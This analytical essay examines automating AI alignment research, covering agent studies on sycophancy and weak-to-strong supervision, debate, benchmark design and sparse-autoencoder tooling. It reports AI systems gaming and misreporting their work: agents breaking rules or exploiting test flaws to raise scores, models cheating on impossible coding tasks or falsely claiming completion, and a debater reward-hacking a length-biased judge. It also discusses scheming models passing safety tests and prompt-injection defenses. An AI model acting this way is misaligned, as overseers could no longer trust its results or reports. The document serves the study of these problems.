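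In this study, a "research direction" is a training method for a fault that someone has already selected, with benchmarks in place, so the results don't show that people can stop choosing directions in the broader sense. Even the agents without a human idea drew on years of human ideas, because all of the agents had the same kind of literature survey. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment doesn't test whether such ideas help. Humans had also made the most important choices already, by deciding that sycophancy is a problem and that particular tests measure it. After that, one more suggestion about training methods adds little, because an agent can try dozens and keep whatever scores best. In a direction with no score, an agent can't sort suggestions this way, so an expert's guess about where to start could be worth much more.

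### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that sounds much harder to measure. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this with current models by having a weak model, in place of a human, label the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model's labels are often wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to outperform it.

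Their measure, the performance gap recovered, works like the closed fraction. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels but gets 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or about 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. This cost around $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. The agents' score came from test data whose labels they hadn't seen, but they could submit answers as often as they liked, so it somewhat overstates how well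 they did.

The methods only partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so this is weak evidence against the agents. But the agents had found methods that fitted the models and data they worked with, as one would expect if the infrastructure influenced which methods they found.

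The choice of models also affected which ideas looked good. Wen and colleagues used small models to keep each training run under two hours. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on showing the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. An agent that sees only the small-model results would reasonably drop these approaches.

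A little human direction helped here, unlike in the study of ten faults. Each of the nine agents received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions, and made much less progress. Even so, they recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline.

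The difference may be due to how vague the suggestions were. A vague suggestion lets an agent find something that works within its own area, whereas an agent given a complete recipe may copy whoever is leading if the recipe fails. Wen and colleagues similarly found during development that agents performed much worse when given detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. But the two studies also used different problems and different versions of Claude, and the disagreement could be chance, since the comparison with undirected agents involved only one team of nine on each side.

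In both studies, some agents broke the rules or exploited flaws in the tests to raise their scores, so people had to check the results.

### How people pass the steering on

Neither study shows which problem the agents would have picked, because people chose the problems, and they chose ones that already had a score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human had in the weak-to-strong study. Chen and colleagues' first reason for studying common faults is that public benchmarks exist. Anthropic acknowledges that weak-to-strong supervision is "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat.

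Infrastructure can therefore steer automated research even if the agents have no preferences of their own. A funder who wants to see progress will give agents tasks where progress is visible. That choice is already rational, and the price of agents makes it more so. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs. Even at $22 an hour, the agent cost in the weak-to-strong study, a funder gets almost seven agent-hours for the price of one human hour. These savings are only available in directions where agents are useful, so a neglected direction now has to be much more promising than an equipped one to be worth the same money.

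The gap between well-equipped and neglected directions is growing as automated research advances the well-equipped ones. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, they found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought its alignment score in Petri audits to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the released model after Anthropic's full training process. The audits covered only the ten faults in the experiment. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, so other people can now use it on any fault that has a suitable test.

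Automation could also help the neglected directions. Wen and colleagues argue that time people spend on well-specified problems is time they can't spend on vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement more, and that agents could take over the well-specified work. If the people who now work on sycophancy moved to agent foundations, automation would make agent foundations less neglected. Neither study looked at what researchers did with the time they saved. The studies of human researchers suggest that some would instead follow the agents to the better-equipped problems.

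### Problems without a score

Chen and colleagues name missing benchmarks as the first way automated alignment could fail. Some faults are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring, but could become dangerous in stronger ones. They write that agents have nothing to improve against for these faults. This is a limitation of the method as they designed it, and they didn't test it by running agents on such a fault. An agent could still read, reason and run experiments without a benchmark. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that in work that is hard to supervise, the results would contain systematic errors that nobody notices.

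Chen and colleagues hope that AI systems will help fill the gap. They propose a model that predicts which faults the next generation of models will have, and a program that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered fault into a full test. If these work, people will have less reason to build benchmarks by hand for faults that show up in conversations. Both tools seem unlikely to help the learning-theoretic agenda, because nobody has transcripts of the problem it studies.

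Supplying one benchmark for a neglected direction probably wouldn't be enough. Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document or web page, and scored the team on only one of the usual benchmarks. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team hadn't optimized for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't optimized for was close to zero. Because the agents had learned to pass particular tests, somebody who wants them to make real progress in a new direction would need several tests that differ from one another, and would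 have to keep at least one hidden.

Benchmarks are only one of the things that make a direction easy to automate. Agents do better when they have plenty of papers, code and data to build on, when feedback is quick and reliable, and when tasks are short. The table rates five kinds of work on these three factors. The ratings are rough judgements, and an expert in any of these areas might change several of them.

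| Work | Papers, code and data | Feedback | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making model training cheaper | Plenty | Clear: the same model for less money | Fairly short |
| Interpretability | A fair amount | Mixed: experiments are quick, but it is often unclear whether an explanation is right | Short |
| Control | Little, because the field is young | Mixed: monitors can face simulated attacks, but real attacks may differ | Fairly short |
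| Debate | Little | Mixed: judges' accuracy is measurable only when someone knows the answer | Medium |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Very little | Poor: a proof checker can confirm a theorem but not its importance | Long |

Capabilities research, in the top row, has the best ratings overall. If ratings like these are roughly right, agents will probably speed up much of the work on making AI more powerful before they speed up most alignment research. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to set up agents for capabilities research.

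The order depends heavily on how much each factor counts, and on what the table leaves out. Theory needs hardly any computing power, so extra agents could work on it without waiting for chips, whereas someone with a new idea for training large models may need a very expensive experiment to test it. Someone who expects chips to be the main bottleneck would rank theory higher. Directions also differ in how much they gain from mediocre work. A control researcher can train a monitor on thousands of clumsy simulated attacks, but thousands of mediocre theorems would waste a mathematician's time.

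Task length is more contentious. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system is trustworthy by giving it real power for years, so alignment researchers already rely on short substitute tests, which agents limited to short tasks might be able to run. Capabilities tests will take longer as models take on jobs that last weeks, which could slow feedback in capabilities research. But Chen and colleagues worry that the more serious alignment failures will appear only over days of work by an agent, which would make alignment experiments slow too.

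For the proposal, the most important difference between these factors is how easily people can change them. People can write tests, collect data and publish worked examples for debate within a year or so, but they can't do much to shorten a deep theoretical problem or remove the need for insight. So a direction that scores badly only because it lacks data and feedback is a better candidate for new infrastructure than one that scores badly on everything.

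### Testing the premise directly

The second premise, that agents left to choose a problem will choose one that already has infrastructure, is still open because the agents in the two studies never chose their own problems. The studies support a weaker claim, that once people have given agents a problem, the agents follow the published methods, the permitted techniques and the benchmarks, and quickly abandon a published method if another scores better on the benchmark. It also seems clear that infrastructure affects which problems people give to agents.

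An experiment could test the premise that automated researchers favor directions that already have infrastructure. Researchers would pick six alignment directions that currently lack it and build a starter kit for each, with a survey, working code and a few tests. Each agent would receive the same budget, short descriptions of all six directions, three of the kits chosen at random, and an instruction to do whatever would help alignment most. Because the kits are assigned at random, the equipped directions would be no better than the others on average. The premise would look false if agents picked an equipped direction about half the time, and true, at least for that version of the agent, if they did so 90% of the time.

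The experiment would need a few human researchers to face the same choice, since the premise is about whether agents do worse than a well-informed person. It would also need experts to grade the results without knowing which kits the agent had. If an agent chose an unequipped direction and produced nothing useful, the lack of equipment would still be a problem even though it hadn't influenced the choice.

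Some of the agents should also get an extra sentence telling them to consider which directions other researchers have neglected. If that sentence were enough to make them choose well, and they then made progress, people could redirect automated research with very little effort and would have much less reason to build infrastructure to steer it. The novelty filter in the study of ten faults gives some reason to expect agents to respond, but the filter blocked unoriginal ideas outright, which is much stronger than a suggestion.

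Sixty runs of eight hours each would cost a little over $10,000 at the price Wen and colleagues report. The six kits would cost far more because people would have to build and check them, but researchers could keep using them whatever the agents chose.

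## Datasets, benchmarks and precise problem statements

Before researchers can write tests for a neglected direction, they have to decide what the tests should measure. This is fairly easy for sycophancy, since most people recognize flattery, but it is most of the work for a worry like "people won't be able to tell whether a very capable AI system is right". Researchers have to state the concern and then formalize it as a question precise enough to answer with a proof, a test or a score. They then choose proxies they can measure today, collect examples, write a scoring rule, hide some of the tests, and check that a higher score means what they hoped.

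Researchers working on debate have taken all of these steps, some of them several times. Their experience shows roughly how much people would still have to decide for an automated researcher.

### Turning a worry into a game

The concern behind debate is that AI systems will increasingly do work no person can check directly, so a model that learns from human approval could learn to be convincing instead of right.

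In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues turned this concern into a game. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument and doesn't have to find the mistakes alone. Because the game has defined rules and payoffs, researchers can prove theorems about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists several theoretical results. One line of work shows how a judge with little computing power could supervise two debaters with much more, and another tries to stop a debater from hiding a flaw inside an argument too complicated to check.

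At this stage, people have to judge whether the game still contains the original concern, which no theorem can settle. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that current protocols assume a person can clearly and correctly answer each of the small questions to which a debate is reduced. On hard research questions, experts may disagree about the small questions too. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, a dishonest debater can learn it and win.

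### Stand-ins for a much smarter debater

Debate is meant for AI systems that are far more capable than their judges, but researchers need to know whether it works before they rely on it. So they create an artificial gap between debater and judge, either by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see, using a weaker model as the judge, or recruiting human judges who know nothing about the subject.

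The results of debate experiments depend heavily on which gap between debaters and judge the researchers choose. In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without the hidden text, debate didn't reliably beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

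Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient proxy, because anyone with a copy can check the right answer. But a superhuman researcher's advantage won't usually come from having read a page that the judge hasn't. Experiments on today's models can't settle which artificial gap between researcher and judge is most like the real one, so someone has to decide that using their own judgment.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose a capability gap that AI companies may face. They had a small Gemini model judge a larger one during training, much as a company might use last year's model to supervise this year's.

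### Finding questions to debate

A good debate question has a right answer that somebody knows but the judge doesn't, and a wrong answer that a debater can plausibly defend. Such questions are surprisingly hard to find in large numbers.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used competition-style maths problems whose final answers a program can check. The collection is proprietary, so outsiders can't use it. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues used a public set of problems that their model could already mostly solve, and limited how long the model could think. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells's team had to weaken the model in this way because the problems were too easy. Anyone outside Google who wants to repeat the DeepMind experiment may therefore first have to find harder problems.

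Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions by hand, covering ten subtopics for each of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question pairs a true and a false general belief with a true and a false specific claim. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. This pairing lets the researchers start with judges who are wrong and see whether a debate corrects them. The dataset is public, but it is small and contains only factual questions.

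Debate datasets can also use questions without known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and measured the models' beliefs before they debated. This can show whether debaters argue better for positions they hold, but not whether the judge reached the right answer.

The largest gap in debate's research infrastructure is probably in datasets and benchmarks. Nobody knows the answers to the questions closest to the original concern, such as whether an experiment on today's models provides any evidence about a much more capable one. Researchers usually substitute questions that are easy for an expert and hard for the judge, and people have to decide how good a substitute they are.

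### Writing the score, and repairing it

In the DeepMind experiment, one player, Alice, solves a maths problem and another, Bob, criticizes her solution. Both are the same model with different instructions. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25.

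This reward measures only who convinced the judge. Kenton and colleagues also had the correct answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used to check on it. They tracked how often Alice was right, and they measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Simple accuracy would be misleading. Suppose Alice gets 75 of 100 problems right, and a judge accepts 74 of her correct answers and 24 of her 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.08.

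When Alice trained without Bob, her reward rose while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. She was learning to fool the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when she trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is modest, but it probably matters more that her accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

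An early version of the game failed because the judge was biased towards long answers. Bob's critiques got longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem. The scoring rule counted these wins, so people had to decide that winning by length didn't count. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they admit that the limit also prevents Bob from explaining complicated flaws. They think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers add some restriction of this kind.

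### Hidden tests and human judges

Kenton and colleagues set aside a random half of their problems to check that Alice hadn't just memorized the other half. Both halves contain the same kind of maths, so the check doesn't show whether debate would help with a safety report. Researchers learn more from a hidden test if it differs from the visible ones in a way that matters, and they have to judge which differences matter.

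For debate, one such difference is who judges. Carro and colleagues showed debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to non-experts, who chose the correct one of two claims 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

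This is awkward for automated research. An agent working on debate would test its ideas on AI judges, because they are fast and cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people. An agent that raised AI judges' scores might settle on methods that do nothing for people, or discard methods that would help people. A debate benchmark for agents should therefore include occasional tests with human judges, which somebody has to organize and pay for.

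Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they say the benefit transferred. Their own statistical test doesn't support this (p = 1.0), so the finding isn't yet a sound basis for further work.

Another idea is to use a jury, hoping that the judges' errors cancel out. David Africa (2026) reports in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that Google DeepMind's work on debate has gone slowly despite a strong team. He mentions two obstacles, which are that jury members made too many of the same mistakes and that the team lacked benchmarks and datasets to improve against. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that no jury method significantly helped AI judges, even when the jury was larger, although a weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In panels of similar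 AI judges that discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

An oversight method that works at today's gap in ability between supervisor and supervised system may not work at a wider one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap. In all four, supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

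### Directions without a score

In a theoretical direction, the best that people can produce may be a well-stated open problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published one called "eliciting latent knowledge" and offered prizes for solutions. The problem is how to get a model to answer a straightforward question honestly when it knows the answer. ARC's researchers test a proposal by looking for a counterexample, a case where the proposed training would still reward a dishonest answer. They evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000.

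An agent could read the failed proposals, suggest new ones and try to break them. But it wouldn't have a score that rises as an idea gets better, and a proposal may lack a counterexample only because nobody has looked hard enough for one. Some theoretical questions are precise enough for a mathematician to write the conjecture in a language that a proof checker can process. The checker then accepts or rejects each proof the agent submits. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

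Research on how people and AI systems work together has the opposite problem. It has a formula and very little data. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, define a successful partnership as one where the person and the AI do better together than either would alone:

r(person and AI) > max(r(person), r(AI))

The reward r depends on everything that has happened between them so far. For example, a programmer who has been misled by bad suggestions checks later ones more carefully.

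The paper draws on a September 2025 workshop with 70 participants from 43 institutions. The barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory, so what r should measure in the formula is still unsettled. They also reported a lack of standard metrics, too little access to good interaction data and test environments, and very few long-term studies. Existing datasets contain plenty of chatbot conversations and coding sessions, but these don't show whether the person worked better with the AI over time. Measuring that could take months of watching real people work, which faster agents won't shorten.

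### Is formalization the bottleneck?

In March 2026, Africa sorted research tasks into four categories by how soon he expected AI systems to take them over. He did this to help his own team plan.

| Category | Examples in alignment | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model; programming a debate protocol from its description | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
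| B. Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new sycophancy test; proving a new property of a debate protocol | Rapid progress, perhaps slower in theory |
| C. Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to write a test and trust it | AI as a sparring partner helps by perhaps a factor of two, with no big change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding which directions deserve more work | Probably the last to be automated |

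He claims that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now formalization and judgement rather than execution. An AI system can suggest twenty ways to make a worry precise, but he thinks it can't yet tell which one captures the original worry. As execution gets easier, people with good judgement become more valuable, because each of their ideas can lead to more work. He concludes that funders should stop paying mainly for people to run experiments, and that his team should build research infrastructure now.

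He already had strong evidence that executing research was coming to require less human effort. He pointed to coding benchmarks on which each new model did better than the last, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, where the best model solved 37.5% of the problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. He tentatively guessed that AI systems would take over well-specified theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than comparable empirical work, so theoretical directions would need human researchers for longer.

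The evidence about formalization is much weaker. Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks readers to tell him about any good benchmarks. His best support is that his team writes, in three of its five research agendas, that it hasn't found the right precise questions. The rest is mostly what he has heard from people at AI companies and elsewhere.

The claim seems right for eliciting latent knowledge, and for human-AI interaction as far as the missing theory goes. It fits debate less well, because debate has had a precise formulation since 2018, and Africa himself uses it as an example of category B. Since then, debate has lacked good questions, judges with varied errors, and tests that people outside one company can run. A direction can be stuck at any of the steps, so "formalize more" is not good advice for every direction. Anybody planning to equip a direction should first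 find out which step is holding it up.

### Turning research judgement into a benchmark

Since Africa wrote, researchers at Anthropic and a fellow in its training programme have built a benchmark for part of category D. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals predicted another's only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After discussion, and counting only the judgements researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then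 kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate an expert would be right 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which supports Africa's view that this kind of judgement is hard to automate. The models did poorly partly because they overrated proposals that answered the question they had been shown, despite instructions not to.

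Going by the schedule in Baig and colleagues' paper, the ratings and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or around an hour for each usable pair. Most funders could afford that, but the work requires ten people who know the field, and the learning-theoretic agenda has three.

The benchmark is also biased toward empirical research, because every proposal is for such work, the raters were empirical researchers, and the questions came from proposals for an empirical fellowship. The final set leaves out most cases where experts disagreed. An agent trained to score well on the benchmark would learn what empirical researchers find obviously good, and might well reject an unusual theoretical idea. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which produce useful results, so expert preference is still a proxy for research quality.

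### What became of the datasets planned in 2022

In 2022 Ought, a small machine learning lab developing the research assistant Elicit, announced its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*. It offered $200 to $2,000 for each description of a task that would help an alignment researcher if an AI could do it. A submission had to describe the user's situation, the input and the desired output, and give 2 to 20 worked examples. It could also list documents to withhold from the AI so that the AI couldn't look up the answer.

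Ought hoped concrete tasks would help settle a disagreement about whether AI could substantially help with alignment. Readers suggested having an AI find hidden errors in old alignment papers, list the standard criticisms of a proposal, or predict why Eliezer Yudkowsky would consider an approach doomed. Many of the submissions were sketches. One contributor, who tried to list the background concepts a reader of a given paper would need, found the examples very hard to write and wasn't happy with the results.

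Ought said it would release the tasks under an open licence, and the organizers promised a summary post. The later posts Ought lists on the Alignment Forum cover other topics, such as a software library and an online lab meeting, and there is no obvious public copy of the dataset. A copy may exist somewhere, but other researchers don't seem to have adopted the dataset.

A simpler project from the same year lasted longer. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected existing writing on alignment and analysed how the field was dividing into subfields. Volunteers at StampyAI, also known as AI Safety Info, took over the software that gathers the texts. This dataset was easier to maintain because a program can collect published papers, whereas Ought needed experts to write examples from scratch. But a collection of published writing is of little use for directions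 on which little has been published.

Around the end of 2022, some people also suggested that alignment researchers record themselves at work. A paper leaves out the failed attempts and changes of mind that led to it, and an AI could learn from these if it had the edit histories, meeting recordings or screen captures. The obvious objections were privacy, the risk of leaking sensitive research, and the unpleasantness of being watched all day. No large public collection of such recordings seems to have resulted.

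*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* has since revived the idea as a way to test agents. It suggests giving an agent the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project and comparing its continuation with what the human researchers did. AI companies may already have something similar for their own staff. Africa reports that Anthropic encourages people to have AI do as much of their job as possible in shared documents, and tells the teams that train the models about the limits they run into. Small theoretical groups have no equivalent, and if their few members move on, nobody is left to record the work.

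### When the measure is wrong

A bad measure can do more damage than a missing one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving, argue that automated research could persuade developers to deploy a dangerous system that all the evidence calls safe. This could happen even if none of the research agents is trying to sabotage the work. The argument has five premises:

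1. Automated alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a hidden goal.

2. Making this estimate involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success, and human judgement about some of them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about how a more capable system will behave. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness.

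3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgement will reproduce its flaws, so their research will contain errors that reviewers don't notice.

4. These errors will be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, repeat one another's mistakes because they share the same training, produce more work than people can read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

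5. Other sciences correct such errors by trial and error, but in alignment the error may come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do these tasks reliably the first time. They see two possible ways to achieve this but think neither is ready. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, and the other is to improve supervision with methods such as debate.

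The second premise looks solid. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the weak points of human supervision. In the *TASTE* study, researchers at first agreed with one another barely more often than chance. This also suggests problems with human judgement, although disagreement isn't the same as everyone making the same mistake.

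For the third premise, Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which, 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These results show that models produce convincing false work, but because testers caught it, the results are weak evidence for errors that nobody can catch.

The fifth premise depends on how AI develops. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may see small failures and correct their methods before a large one occurs. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot, but they doubt that methods tested on these models will keep working on systems that exceed human ability.

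Their argument applies to anyone building benchmarks. People now invent the measures, and agents raise the scores. Later, agents may invent measures too, and a flaw in one would affect every study that uses it, which is a reason for people to write careful measures now. But a human-made benchmark has the same weakness if thousands of agents use it. A mistake that would have spoiled one paper could then mislead a whole research direction within weeks.

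### Several measures instead of one

The natural reply is to use several independent measures and keep some hidden, as Anthropic did in the study of ten alignment failures. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks people could check a case for a system's safety reasonably well through independent lines of evidence, though others suspect this works only if the case needs no superhuman arguments.

Using several measures helps, because a method that has merely learned to pass one test will usually fail a different one. How much it helps depends on how independent the measures are. Suppose a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, such as a mistaken theory of how models form goals, and that a scheming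 model always passes when the assumption is false. The chance that it passes all ten is then about 1 in 10, and adding ten more tests based on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

A shared mistake is less likely when different people build the tests, with different methods and without using the model under study, but the tests can still share assumptions held by the whole field. Hidden tests also become less useful over time, since developers learn something about a test whenever they act on its result. All of the tests are proxies, because nobody can safely give a powerful system real control to see whether it abuses it. When two good proxies disagree, a person has to decide which to believe, which is itself a fuzzy task.

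Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that would at least measure the problem. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors missed would show which kinds of review work. It would probably underestimate how many real errors get missed, because somebody knew about the planted ones from the start.

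## Shared software and trained models

A researcher with a precise question and a good test may still need months of engineering before the first real experiment. Shared software and trained models remove much of this work, so people can start without a team of engineers. They also make results easier to compare, because two groups that load the same model through the same library can rule out many accidental differences between their experiments.

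Interpretability is the closest thing in alignment to a test of the proposal. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers built excellent shared tools for one interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, and then found the method weaker than they had hoped.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything by itself and may be high for several unrelated topics. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers, called a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to recover those directions.

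It does so in two steps. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them as:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations. The first step turns it into a much longer list, f(x), often 32 times as long, and the function σ sets nearly all the entries to zero. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that remain. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize:

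‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations, the second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will represent a recognizable concept, such as flattery. The method's main attraction is that it needs no labeled examples. But the formula doesn't refer to concepts, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything.

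### The tools

Neel Nanda created the software library TransformerLens in 2022. It loads a language model and lets a researcher read or change the activations at any point inside the model. A commenter on the funding platform Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that depend on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The commenter was endorsing a funding request, but anyone can check the count.

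SAELens, a library led by Joseph Bloom, does a similar job for training and loading SAEs. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, maintainer Bryce Meyer announced that he had removed TransformerLens's own SAE code and directed users to SAELens. In March 2024, Bloom and Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can type a sentence and see which latents respond to it.

Researchers using these tools still had to find or train an SAE. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and said the high cost of such a collection had limited research outside industry.

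### One experiment, with and without them

Suppose a student wants to know whether Gemma 2 9B has a latent for flattery, and whether turning it down makes the model less sycophantic. The table compares her work with and without the shared tools. The figures for the work the tools save her come from Lieberum and colleagues. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Step | On her own | With shared tools |
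|---|---|---|
| Get at the model's activations | Write and debug code for this model | Load the model in TransformerLens |
| Collect training data | Run the model on 8 billion tokens and store about 100 tebibytes of activations for one layer | Nothing |
| Supply the data quickly | Build a system that reads more than a gibibyte per second | Nothing |
| Train the SAE | Try several settings for sparsity and learning rate | Download one with SAELens |
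| Check the SAE | Measure how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x | Read the published results |
| Find a latent for flattery | Collect texts that activate thousands of latents, and label them | Search Neuronpedia |
| Turn the latent down and compare the model's answers | Run the experiment | Run the experiment |

Only the last row is research on flattery. The student could manage with a smaller SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. But they used someone else's open-source training library.

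A student who uses shared tools also inherits other people's mistakes. DeepMind trained its first SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 without any of the model's own responses, and the team later suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat. If the student found no latent for flattery, the problem might be the SAE rather than her idea.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task.

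The team trained detectors to recognize harmful requests, using about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on other datasets and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. They expected a detector that used only a few latents to do well on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training set. They compared this approach with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the raw activations.

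The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

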